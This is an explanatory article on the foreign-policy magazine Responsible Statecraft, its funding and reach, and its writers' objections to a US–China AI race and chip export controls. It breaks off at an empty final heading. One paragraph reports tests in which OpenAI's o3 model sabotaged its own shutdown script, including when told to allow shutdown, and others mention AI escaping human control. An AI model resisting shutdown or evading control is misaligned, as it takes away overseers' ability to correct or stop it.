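# Responsible Statecraft and its criticism of the US–China AI race

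## What is Responsible Statecraft, and whom does it reach?

Responsible Statecraft is an online magazine about US foreign policy. The Quincy Institute for Responsible Statecraft, a Washington, D.C., think tank founded in 2019, publishes it and argues for fewer wars and more diplomacy. Most of the magazine's articles criticize American military interventions, arms spending and commitments abroad. Some of its writers apply the same outlook to artificial intelligence. They object to the idea of an "AI race" in which the United States or China gains a lasting advantage by reaching some capability first. They also write about limits on chip sales to China and the Pentagon's spending on military AI.

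It helps to know who makes those arguments, who pays for them and whether anyone in power reads them, though their merit depends mostly on their content.

### The magazine and its staff

The institute had five founders: Andrew Bacevich, a historian and former Army officer; Trita Parsi, who had led the National Iranian American Council; the historian Stephen Wertheim; the journalist Eli Clifton; and the foreign policy specialist Suzanne DiMaggio. It is named after John Quincy Adams, who said as secretary of state in 1821 that America "goes not abroad in search of monsters to destroy."

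The magazine inherited writers and readers from LobeLog, an older blog mainly about US policy in the Middle East. Jim Lobe, who ran it, was for some 30 years the Washington bureau chief of the news agency Inter Press Service. On December 4, 2019, Lobe (2019) announced in *After 12 Years, LobeLog Bids Farewell* that the blog would stop and its work would continue at Responsible Statecraft. By then LobeLog had run more than 7,500 articles by more than 400 contributors, and Lobe expected current contributors to keep writing for the new site. The archive stayed at its old address. At the end of 2024, the magazine still told subscribers in its email footer that LobeLog was now Responsible Statecraft.

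Responsible Statecraft has a small staff. Its staff page lists Kelley Beaucar Vlahos as editor-in-chief, Connor Echols as managing editor, and Stavroula Pabst and Blaise Malley as reporters, with Lobe as contributing editor and Clifton as investigative journalist at large. Vlahos came from *The American Conservative* and earlier spent 15 years as a political reporter for Fox News online. Malley has written for the left-leaning magazines *The Nation* and *The New Republic*. This mix of backgrounds may explain why AllSides, which rates the political slant of news outlets, rated the magazine "Center" in October 2024. AllSides has low confidence in the rating, which rests on one staff member's review. The rating also measures left-right slant, so it does not reflect the magazine's openly partisan position on the use of force.

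Responsible Statecraft publishes some original reporting, such as *How a little-known embassy aide hijacked US Israel policy* (2025), for which Echols interviewed current and former State Department officials. Much of the rest is commentary by outsiders, such as Scott Hibbard's essay on the lessons of the war on terror, *25 years after 9/11, the US still doesn't know* (2026). Commentaries usually run to between 800 and 1,200 words, and quick responses to the news to half that, which leaves little room for technical detail. The editors do not accept AI-generated text.

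Responsible Statecraft's menu has headings for the military-industrial complex (President Eisenhower's name for the shared interests of the armed forces and arms makers), Washington politics, the media, global crises and the regions of the world. It has none for technology, so articles on AI appear under other headings. For example, *Iran has a powerful card up its sleeve* (2026), a November 30 article on the economic damage Iran could do by attacking AI infrastructure in the Gulf, ran under "Middle East".

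Quincy Institute's *About Us* describes the magazine as one of the institute's three lines of work, alongside research and advice to members of Congress, and both Vlahos and Clifton are senior advisors at the institute. According to a notice on the site, authors' views are not necessarily the institute's, but under the submission guidelines, articles should "generally reflect" the magazine's mission. A single article therefore can't be taken as institute policy, but the magazine is likely to publish a narrower range of opinion than a newspaper's op-ed page.

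### Who pays

The first large grants came from opposite ends of American politics. George Soros's Open Society Foundations and the Charles Koch Foundation each gave half a million dollars toward the launch, and individual donors added about $800,000. The Quincy Institute's early donor list, *Our Financial Supporters*, includes both foundations in its top bracket.

Stand Together Trust, part of the philanthropic network that Koch founded, still gives at least $500,000 a year, but Soros's organizations have since dropped to lower donor brackets. Quincy Institute's *Annual Report 2023* (2023), which covers gifts from 2022, lists the Open Society Policy Center at $250,000 to $499,999. For 2024, the Open Society Foundations gave between $100,000 and $249,999, according to Quincy Institute's *Annual Report 2025* (2025). Besides Stand Together Trust, the donors of $500,000 or more that year were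 the Peaceshares Fund and the Lorien Fund at Fidelity Charitable. Carnegie Corporation, Ford and the Rockefeller Brothers Fund were in the next bracket down. The Ford Foundation approved a further $550,000 in May 2025, for use until March 2027. Stephen Heintz, who chairs the institute's board, is also president of the Rockefeller Brothers Fund.

In 2024 the institute took in $5.4 million and spent $7.4 million. This shortfall is probably less serious than it looks, because the institute had recorded $8.9 million in income and spent $6.1 million the year before, and some of that income came from grants meant to last several years.

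The institute takes no money from foreign governments, weapons contractors or the US government, though foreign governments may cover staff members' conference costs with management's approval. Several of the institute's funding rules also cover the magazine. When the magazine commissions a piece, for example, the author must disclose funding from any government that stands to benefit from the piece's recommendations.

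This matters more than it would at most magazines, because its writers often attack other think tanks for taking arms makers' money and have lately begun to criticize newer defense technology firms too. The institute mostly meets its own standard by publishing the name of every donor of $5,000 or more. But a name such as "Lorien Fund at Fidelity Charitable" refers to a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity through which a person can give without being named. The 2024 donor list includes no AI developer or chipmaker. It does include the East West Bank Foundation, which gave between $50,000 and $99,999 and whose parent bank does business between the United States and China. That gift is a small share of the budget, but it is relevant to readers of the China coverage.

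### Restraint, primacy and the security dilemma

The institute advocates restraint, the view that the United States should use force rarely, keep fewer military commitments abroad and rely more on diplomacy. Supporters of the opposing view, primacy, believe that American security depends on the country remaining the strongest military power in every major region. They say US strength deters rivals and reassures allies, some of whom might otherwise build nuclear weapons.

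Heintz wrote in the Quincy Institute's *Annual Report 2024* (2024) that keeping up American dominance is "neither desirable, nor possible." A person could accept either claim without the other. The claim that it isn't possible rests on the view that China is already a technological and economic superpower.

Restrainers want the country to be heavily involved abroad, mostly through talks, trade and international bodies, and many would keep some alliances and some military aid. Critics often call restraint isolationism, but isolationists want the country out of alliances and foreign quarrels almost entirely, and some would also cut back trade.

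When restrainers write about rival powers, they rely heavily on the security dilemma, a term the political scientist John Herz coined in 1950. In a simple example, two neighboring countries each want only to be left alone. The first builds a missile shield, which its generals see as purely defensive. The second country's generals see that the first could now strike and then stop any retaliation, so they buy enough extra missiles to get through the shield. The first country takes those missiles as proof that it was right to worry and enlarges the shield. Both countries end up poorer and in more danger, even though neither lied or planned an attack.

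Robert Jervis, another political scientist, argued in 1978 that the problem is worst when neither side can tell defensive from offensive equipment and when striking first gives an advantage.

This reasoning works only if both governments mainly want to be safe. If one of them does want to expand, the other is right to see a threat, and holding back makes expansion easier. Much of the dispute between supporters of restraint and supporters of primacy is about what the other government wants, which outsiders can rarely determine.

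### What critics say about the institute

The most damaging dispute so far was over Ukraine. In the summer of 2022 Paul Eaton, a retired Army major general, resigned from the institute's board. Days later Joe Cirincione, a nonresident fellow who had helped raise its early money, also left. Other Quincy experts wanted the Biden administration to press Ukraine toward a peace deal that would let Russia keep some of the land it had seized. In an interview for Mother Jones' *America's Top Anti-War Think Tank Is Fracturing Over Ukraine* (2022), Cirincione complained that these colleagues ignored the horrors of the invasion and saved nearly all their criticism for the United States, NATO and Ukraine. He also said nobody could find in-depth criticism in Responsible Statecraft of Russia's stated reasons for the war.

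Parsi called this "not only false but bewildering" and said Cirincione had wanted the whole institute to adopt one fellow's position. Bacevich, Parsi and Lora Lumpe, the institute's chief executive, replied more fully in *Quincy Institute's Position on Russia-Ukraine*. They condemned the invasion as illegal, backed US help for Ukraine's self-defense, and put avoiding a direct US–Russia war above every other aim, because such a war could turn nuclear. They also quoted colleagues who had called Russia's conduct "deeply criminal" and "illegal and brutal".

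This list of harsh adjectives about how Russia fights rebuts the charge that the institute took Moscow's side, but it is not the sustained criticism of Russia's case for war that Cirincione had asked for.

Nonzero's *Anti-war think tank attacked* compared the two departures with the 13 board members and 37 nonresident fellows, and called the split a hairline fracture. The comparison is fair, but Nonzero is not neutral, since Echols was once its managing editor. The New Republic also thought Cirincione's exit might not be very newsworthy on its own, but treated it as a sign of wider strain among people who want a less militarized foreign policy. Cirincione's question also applies to China, where a reader can ask whether the magazine scrutinizes the Chinese government enough alongside Washington.

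The institute has already drawn some criticism over China. In April 2021 the online magazine *Tablet* reported that two of the institute's nonresident fellows rejected the argument that China's persecution of the Uyghurs amounts to genocide.

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, made a harsher accusation in January 2020, calling the institute an "isolationist, blame America First money pit". He also accused it of antisemitism, saying its scholars blamed Jewish money for the failures of US foreign policy. Bacevich called the claim absurd. *The Jerusalem Post* has separately described several fellows as controversial for their remarks about pro-Israel lobbying. Those remarks are the fellows' own and do not show that the institute holds the view Cotton attributed to it. The label "isolationist" fits the institute poorly, since it supported aid to Ukraine and spends much of its time on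 diplomacy.

The political scientists Daniel Deudney and John Ikenberry raised a more theoretical objection in the journal *Survival* in 2021. They too want limits on how states use power, but they object that the institute relies on bargains that governments strike when it suits them. They think liberal internationalism, the tradition of binding states through lasting institutions and shared rules, has a better historical record. The difference matters for controlling a dangerous technology because a bargain can end when one side stops finding it useful, while an institution with inspectors and a budget is harder to leave.

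The Quincy Institute has since done some work of the kind Deudney and Ikenberry favor. It brought together 130 leaders from 40 countries, who produced 20 proposals for reforming world institutions, including the UN Security Council. One proposal deals with "rogue artificial intelligence".

### Who reads it

Nearly all the readership figures come from the institute. In October 2023 it expected more than 6 million page views for the year, which it credited to a redesigned website, two new full-time reporters and its social media strategy. At the end of 2024 Vlahos told subscribers in an email that the year's total was nearly 10 million. The forecast for 2025 was "more than 10 million". So page views grew by more than half in a year and then roughly levelled off. The annual reports for 2023 to 2025 don't give subscriber numbers.

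Page views overstate the number of readers. The traffic analyst Similarweb (2026) estimated that in February 2026 the average visitor to the site opened 1.55 pages and stayed for about a minute. At that rate, 10 million page views would come from roughly 6.5 million visits, and from far fewer people, since regular readers return. A minute is too short to read a 1,000-word article, so these rough estimates suggest that many visitors read only the headline and a few paragraphs.

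Similarweb ranked the site 102,529th in the world that month. It ranked *Foreign Policy*, a long-established commercial magazine on the same subjects, 51,613th. Responsible Statecraft's rank is respectable for a publication with a handful of staff.

### Who cites it

The evidence of quotes and coverage in other media is mostly about the Quincy Institute's experts, and less about its magazine. Ben Freeman, who runs the institute's program on money and influence in foreign policy, testified at a Senate hearing in 2023 about Saudi Arabia's political influence in the United States. According to the institute, *The Washington Post*, *Politico*, the Associated Press and *Sports Illustrated* covered the testimony. The institute also counted 657 appearances by its people on television, radio and online media in roughly the first ten months of that year.

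Counts like that need some care. A list of press mentions that the Quincy Institute (2024) emailed in April 2024 includes *Breitbart*, on the right, and *The Intercept*, on the left, which supports its claim to reach across party lines. But the list also includes articles from Responsible Statecraft, which the institute itself publishes.

Large newspapers have quoted Quincy much less than its bigger rivals, at least on Ukraine. An article at Common Dreams (2022), a progressive news site, compared it with the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an older and more hawkish think tank. *New York Times* news stories quoted the center almost 10 times as often as Quincy, and another paper quoted it 30 times as often. The article plainly favored Quincy, but anyone with a newspaper database can repeat the count.

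The magazine has some supporters in Congress. Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, has written for it. *Press Releases & Announcements*, from the magazine's publisher, the Quincy Institute, records an award to Representatives Ro Khanna, a Democrat, and Thomas Massie, a Republican. The institute also runs a six-week course for congressional staff from both parties and wrote policy guides for candidates in the 2026 congressional elections. These ties show access, but members who write for the magazine or accept its publisher's prize mostly agreed with it beforehand.

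### Whether it changes decisions

The Quincy Institute's leaders say it has influenced policy. In the 2024 report, Heintz credited it with "effective coalitions" on ending the war in Afghanistan and on preventing a new military alliance with Saudi Arabia. The next year's report describes work with France, Italy, Indonesia and Spain on a plan for a Palestinian state. According to the institute, the plan led to a UN declaration, which helped prompt the Trump administration's proposal to end the war in Gaza. The institute may be right, but each of those decisions had many causes and many advocates, and the reports do not address what would have happened without Quincy.

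Defeats are easier to identify. Parsi opposed the American strikes on Iran in June 2025 and the 2026 war, and both went ahead. In December 2024 the institute and several other organizations opposed renewing the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which pushes for tougher policy on China, including on technology. The House kept the committee in the Congress that began the next month.

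The institute's 2024 report on its achievements mentions AI once, in the proposal on rogue AI, and the 2025 report does not mention it at all. The page-view totals do not separate articles about AI from those about Gaza or Ukraine, the subjects Vlahos named first when telling readers how the magazine had reached nearly 10 million.

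## Why do its writers object to an AI race with China?

Responsible Statecraft's writers make five arguments against an AI race with China. It is unclear what winning would mean. A lead would not last, or would not let its holder dominate the other country. Racing makes AI less safe and war more likely. Talk of a Chinese threat helps companies that want public money and light regulation. The two governments could cooperate instead.

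Not every writer at the magazine makes all five claims. Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'* is mostly about companies and safety. It dates from 2024, since it calls Trump a former president and covers a fight over a California bill, SB 1047. Its author wants lawmakers to regulate AI soon but does not propose a deal with Beijing. Other critics of the race argue that winning is unclear or that a lead would fade, but this author does not.

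Jake Werner, who directs the Quincy Institute's East Asia program, wrote about the wider US–China relationship in Responsible Statecraft's *Trump and Xi meet on a 'rotting' diplomatic foundation* (2026), published on September 22. In a separate interview with the Chinese state newspaper *China Daily*, Dang's *Quincy researcher* (2025), he called for the two countries to work together on AI.

### What would winning mean?

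American officials have defined winning the race in at least two ways. Under President Biden, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the goal was to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental work, before China did. Several of Trump's advisers doubted that AGI was close. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack". A country could win the research race to AGI and still lose the competition for sales that Sacks described, or the reverse.

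China seems to care a good deal about sales. *China Is Running a Different AI Race* (Osaji, 2026) describes a strategy of cheap, exportable, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. China's main plan for spreading AI through its economy does not mention AGI, as Transformer points out, and in the five-year plan of March 2026 China promises only to "explore development paths" for AGI.

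Some of this evidence is becoming outdated. In November 2026, jacquesthibs (2026) reported in *Trump on superintelligence* that leaders of Chinese labs were talking openly about AI that improves itself. One lab, Zhipu, wants its next model to be "fully self-training". China's modest spending on AGI may also reflect a shortage of chips more than a lack of interest. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting on sheer computing power would make little sense for labs with fewer advanced chips and less capital. That explains why they are holding back now, but it would not stop them once they had the chips.

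A country can also lose an AI race that has no finish line, because a lead of a few months could matter in computer security even if nobody ever builds AGI. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) give two examples in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. Whoever has such a model first can repair their own systems or break into other people's. Five months earlier, Anthropic had reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group used its Claude Code tool to carry out 80 to 90 percent of a spying campaign against about 30 targets, and that the group broke into roughly four of them. A note at the end of the paper discloses that Claude largely wrote the section with these examples.

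### Would a lead last, and what would it buy?

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released r1, a model about as good as recent American reasoning models. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, took China's progress as a reason to collaborate, since there seems little point in racing if a rival can catch up that fast.

But the bare claim that no lead would last looks weak, because a lead in hardware is different from a lead in methods. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* grants that each country soon picks up or steals most of the other's advances. The quality of a large model still depends mainly on compute, the processing power used to train it, and the United States has more of it. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that American and allied control over key inputs has a half-life of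 five to ten years.

The critics are more persuasive when they ask what a lead in AI would achieve. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in September 2026 that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the United States and the world. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserted the danger more than demonstrated it. Bauschard asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy, minerals, alliances and logistics also matter, and what China would do if it saw the United States about to gain an overwhelming advantage.

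One possible answer is that AI will take over AI research. A lab that is a few months ahead could then extend its lead, and its systems could go on to improve factories and weapons too. Bauschard replies that if AI becomes powerful enough to overwhelm everything else, nobody should assume that the United States will still control it. Amodei warns in the same essay that AI could escape human control. Haste is therefore most dangerous in the scenario where a lead matters most, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to win by going faster.

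### Does racing make AI and war more dangerous?

In a 2024 article, a Responsible Statecraft writer fears that people in a hurry will give too little weight to warnings about particular AI projects. The main evidence comes from OpenAI, where Jan Leike, who had led safety work, resigned and complained that the team never got the resources it had been promised and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The writer concedes that secrecy hides any similar cases in military AI, and says only that they are easy to imagine.

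OpenAI's example supports a narrower claim than the author needs. The author acknowledges that the pressure on Leike's team was commercial, and OpenAI's closest competitors at the time were American, so a truce with China would have left that pressure in place.

Supporters of the race reply that delay is the bigger risk. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by former Google chief Eric Schmidt, warned in 2021 that slow adoption would leave later generations with outdated tools against a modern adversary. Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to go "as quickly as possible", but they cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs. It did so in 7 of 100 runs even when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. They treat this as a reason to limit who gets such systems, but it is at least as good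 a reason to test a country's own systems more carefully.

The 2024 article offers little about war beyond a comparison with the nuclear arms race and a scholar's remark that market forces outside governments' control drive the security dilemma in AI. If the scholar is right, diplomacy is harder too, because a government can only promise what it can make its companies do. *Private Finance and the Quest to Remake Modern Warfare*, a paper from the Quincy Institute, not the magazine, leaves open whether new high-tech weapons will deter China or set off a costly arms race.

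Werner's article gives a better example of escalation, from trade. In 2025 Trump raised tariffs on China to 145 percent, China cut off rare earth elements that American industry and the military need, and both sides backed down. Five months later the US Commerce Department greatly expanded its blacklist of Chinese companies, and China responded with much wider controls on rare earths. Trump threatened to cancel a meeting with Xi, then changed course when he learned what his own administration had done. Werner attributes some of the calm since then to a "balance of economic terror", and thinks the calm is leading to complacency.

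### Who gains from talk of a Chinese threat?

According to the 2024 article, Meta spent more than $85 million campaigning against AI regulation through a group called the American Edge Project, whose ads called such rules "pro-China legislation". The investor Marc Andreessen said that policymakers who favored regulation became willing to help American companies once the conversation turned to China.

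Transformer found the same habit going back years. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions in public money to keep up. One official later decided that the warning was a sales pitch. In its comments on the Trump administration's AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules.

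These two accounts are not fully independent. Shakeel Hashim, whom the magazine's author interviewed, edits *Transformer* and co-wrote the research behind its article. However, *Transformer* discloses that its main funder also funded two of the research groups it names as promoters of the race idea, so it did not shield groups connected to its funder.

A company can profit from warning about China even if the warning is true. Companies also disagree about what the race requires. Anthropic wants tighter limits on chip sales to China, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, says America wins by selling its technology to the world. In September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other firms made commitments on a proposed slowdown, the subject of Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). Those commitments do not fit well with the idea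 that the industry brings up China only to escape limits.

The industry's claims about China are still worth checking against evidence from China, but the magazine's 2024 article doesn't do this. It contains nothing about what the Chinese government, army or companies are doing with AI. Cirincione complained about a similar gap in the magazine's coverage of Russia.

### When does restraint make sense?

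Whether to hold back depends on what each government wants. Suppose the United States and China can each either restrain their AI development or race. The scores in this example are invented, and higher is better.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US restrains | US 4, China 4 | US 1, China 3 |
| US races | US 3, China 1 | US 2, China 2 |

In this table each side prefers mutual restraint (4) to a lead of its own (3), so the United States should show restraint if it expects China to do the same. If it expects China to race, it should race too, because racing then gives it 2 and restraint only 1. If *p* is the chance that China shows restraint, the average US payoff is 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, from restraint and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, from racing. Restraint is the better choice when *p* is above one half. The advice is to raise each side's confidence in the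 other through measures such as talks, published plans and inspections.

Now suppose that each side values a lead at 5 instead of 3. Each side then does better by racing, whether its rival holds back (5 against 4) or races (2 against 1). Both race and score 2, although both would have preferred the 4 they would get if both held back. Reassurance no longer helps, because a government that feels sure of its rival's restraint gains the most by cheating.

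A penalty could still help. Suppose a cheat who gets caught loses 3 points, and inspectors catch cheats with probability *q*. Cheating on a partner who restrains now earns 5 − 3*q* on average, which is less than the 4 earned by restraining too if *q* is above one third. So inspections don't need to be perfect, but the punishment has to be heavy and has to be carried out.

If only China prefers a lead, American restraint without a penalty gives the United States a score of 1, the worst in the table. This is roughly Dodge and Hochberg's view, while Werner's hopes for cooperation fit the first version better.

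The terms of a deal also matter. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will not accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. In the example, a freeze at today's levels might be worth only 1.5 to China, less than the 2 it gets when both race, so China would refuse the deal however good the inspections were. Salib wants Washington to use "the threat of throttling" to get a mutual deal, which would in effect lower China's score for racing. A more generous deal would instead raise its score for restraint.

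### Would China keep an agreement?

Dodge and Hochberg argue that American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that nobody enforced it in China. China is also behind in the most advanced models and hardware, so it gains from any rule that slows the leader.

They add that inspectors would have nothing to count, because the same model can do legal work, write scam emails and help design proteins in a single day with no visible change in anyone's stockpile. They recommend instead denying China the inputs to AI, including chips, chipmaking tools, cloud access and skilled people.

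The point about counting holds for finished models but is much weaker for hardware, which Dodge and Hochberg themselves call the most visible part of the problem. If American officials can track advanced chips well enough to keep them out of China, inspectors could use some of the same methods to check a limit on large data centers. The paper describes plenty of smuggling and rented cloud access, but if these defeat the inspectors, they will also defeat a policy of denying China advanced computing power.

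Its historical example is also mixed. Other countries knew that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles and did nothing about it. They lacked the will to act, which better inspections would not have changed, but this doesn't show that inspections can't work.

Other forms of cooperation require much less. University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) argues for safety measures that don't require trust, sharing advanced models or an American slowdown. Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026), in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, similarly think that neither country is ready to slow down but that they have plenty to discuss. Dodge and Hochberg's objections are weaker against a hotline than against a cap on computing power, because a country would gain little by cheating on a hotline.

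### What the 2026 talks produced

The Trump administration spent much of the year talking about a race. In June Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) played a clip of Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saying that China was "trailing substantially" and that the United States wanted to keep its lead. By September the two governments had held what Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, called their first AI dialogue, even as Trump rejected guardrails in public. (Biden administration officials had in fact met Chinese counterparts about AI in Geneva in May 2024.)

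Before Xi's visit to Washington that month, Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI Safety* that they expected little agreement. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, saw an opening only for narrow cooperation on the worst risks. After the visit, Prescott (2026) wrote in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety* that both governments and the AI industry had chosen ceremony over action.

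Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, as jacquesthibs recounts, Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" on AI, and Bessent said they had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. China's short official record of the meeting adds little detail.

This is some progress, but a weak test of whether the two countries can restrain each other. Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's "joint guardrails" are broader but vaguer, and the phrase alone commits neither country to a limit or an inspection. Werner and other supporters of cooperation can fairly say the talks show that Washington can negotiate about AI while still trying to stay ahead, though Dodge and Hochberg are also right that neither side has yet given up anything it wanted.

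The supporters got a better sign from Beijing a few days before the Shenzhen meeting, when *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI might develop aims that conflict with what people expect of it, and might even threaten humanity's survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called it the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. If Party leaders share that fear, they may well prefer mutual restraint to a Chinese lead. But the article did not call for a slowdown, and it may express only the journal's view.

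## What do its writers say about chip export controls?

Responsible Statecraft has published few articles mainly about chip export controls, the US rules that limit sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Its most detailed article on them is from January 2025. Two more, from May and November 2026, are about AI data centers in the Persian Gulf, where Washington attached conditions to its chip approvals.

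The magazine's writers and other critics make four objections: the controls fail to slow China, they speed up China's own chip industry, they hurt American companies and allies, and they raise the risk of conflict. Answering one objection doesn't necessarily answer the others. For example, showing that the controls slow China would not address the worry about conflict, because controls can provoke China even if they fail to slow it, and may provoke it more if they succeed, since they do more harm.

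### What the controls restrict

In October 2022 the Biden administration effectively barred companies from selling China the most powerful AI chips and the machines needed to make them. According to Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025), officials wanted to cut off the chips that support China's military modernization, surveillance and broader economy. The rules also apply abroad, so a Taiwanese factory that uses American equipment can't make such chips for a Chinese customer.

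A company with fewer chips trains smaller models, serves fewer users and runs fewer experiments. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) compares these experiments to chemistry, where failed mixtures also use up material. A Chinese lab could therefore release an excellent model and still have too few chips for the experiments needed to develop the next one.

Washington has changed the limits often. After Nvidia designed weaker chips that fell just under them, Washington tightened the limits in 2023 and required licenses for exports to more than 40 countries that might pass chips on to China. A month later, as the Stimson Center's *The "Chokepoint" Fallacy of Tech Export Controls* recounts, the media reported another line of Nvidia chips made to fit the rules. One such chip, the H20, has about 15 percent of the Nvidia H100's raw processing speed but more memory, which makes it better at running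 models than at training them.

In January 2025 Biden announced a chip export rule that sorted countries into three tiers, and Trump scrapped it that May. Trump's officials had stopped H20 sales to China in April, but they reversed that decision three months later, as Becher describes in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. That December Trump let Nvidia sell China the H200, which has more than six times the H20's raw speed. According to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Wins Trump’s Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025), the terms were a 25 percent surcharge and shipments only to "approved customers".

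The administration has also tightened some rules, restricting Chinese companies' access to advanced chips through units outside mainland China. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, 2026, describes a choice between bargaining the controls away and enforcing them firmly, and predicts an outcome between the two.

### The magazine's attack on the three-tier rule

*Targeting China, Biden fires a big tech salvo at the entire world*, published by Responsible Statecraft in January 2025, discusses a chip export rule from the end of Biden's presidency. Under the rule, close allies would keep free access to American chips, adversaries such as China and Russia would get almost none, and all other countries would face a cap. The article points out that the favored countries were mostly old security allies that were already rich. It predicts that other countries would see the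 caps as an attempt to hold back their development, perhaps with "racial overtones". Portugal faced the cap despite belonging to NATO and the EU, possibly because a Chinese company owns about a fifth of its main electricity firm. India faced it too, although Washington was courting it as a partner against China.

The article's strongest point is that the rule could have undermined the US goal of getting companies to move their supply chains out of China. That goal depends on other countries hosting the supply chains, but the rule in effect asked many of those countries to cut their own technology ties with China, and some would probably have refused.

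The author relies on the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, to assess whether the controls would work. ITIF predicted lost sales, poor enforcement and an opening for Chinese suppliers. It also argued that many weaker chips can do the work of a few strong ones. Later, in the spring, ITIF (2025) counted 120 countries that would face caps.

ITIF wants American companies to lead in technology and does not advocate restraint. Its supporters include corporations. The magazine's author openly places the companies among the "Openers", who want more trade, but repeats ITIF's technical claims without testing them. The magazine's 2024 article on AI companies treated industry warnings about regulation more skeptically.

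Because Trump dropped the rule before it took effect, nobody can check the forecasts of resentment in India or Southeast Asia.

### Have the controls failed?

If chip export controls were meant to stop China from building good AI models, they have failed. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, led all open-weight models on an index from the tester Artificial Analysis, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Amazon had just released Ergo as an American alternative to Chinese models, and The Rundown AI reported that Kimi beat it on two coding tests. The strongest American models, whose weights are not public, are still some months ahead.

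Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) acknowledges that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing resources. But they did not stop DeepSeek from releasing a strong model far more cheaply than its American competitors, which Chatham House attributes to better memory management and synthetic data.

Defenders of the controls have a good reply. DeepSeek ran Asia's first cluster of 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, which it acquired before the controls, and RAND thinks that head start may explain much of its efficiency gains. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the chip bans were the company's problem and that money never had been. American labs can also copy an efficient method and run it on far more hardware. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology at Biden's National Security Council, argues in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that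 Huawei can't catch Nvidia and that the controls show signs of working.

The best recent evidence supports McGuire. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI published *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*. It estimated that Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more power for the same work. This also weakens ITIF's point about using many weak chips, since a country that is short of chips can't easily make up for weak ones by using more of them.

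Epoch AI's 7 percent figure compares two sites, not the two countries. Chinese companies can spread their work over many sites or rent computing power abroad. Some of the gap may also come from lower spending. Anyone with Nvidia chips can run an open-weight model such as Kimi, so a chip shortage in China does little to stop foreigners from using it.

Smuggling makes the gap smaller than the rules intend. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of chips being diverted. At a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, he testified that he now believed computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled, but maintained that Nvidia had complied with the rules, PBS News reported. A Justice Department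 official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company.

Pao (2026), in *Nvidia chip export loophole clouds US-China AI summit talks*, describes a legal loophole involving the American subsidiary of a Chinese server maker on a US blacklist. Scissors and Wong (2026), in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, complain that Washington says it wants to win the AI race while "aggressively protecting loopholes" for China. They see leaks as a reason to enforce the controls properly. Jake Werner of the Quincy Institute, whom the Stimson Center quotes, thinks any such scheme "inevitably leaves gaps and loopholes", however carefully officials design it.

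The history of CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies limited technology sales to the Soviet bloc, supports Werner's argument. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), CoCom's growing list of controlled goods weakened enforcement and encouraged members to defect, and the Soviet Union still got key technologies. Coordinating allies is no easier today. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* points out that they have not given their own controls the worldwide reach of the American rules, so their companies can keep trading with China through overseas subsidiaries.

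But export controls can still cause a shortage even if some chips get through. The evidence from 2026 fits the view that controls can delay China but can't secure lasting American leadership. This middle view is close to Wessner's in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (2026). How much a delay matters depends partly on whether AI is about to take over much of AI research, which Rhodium Group considers the central question in the debate. If it is, a chip shortage would also limit how many AI systems China could use as researchers.

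### Have they sped up China's chip industry?

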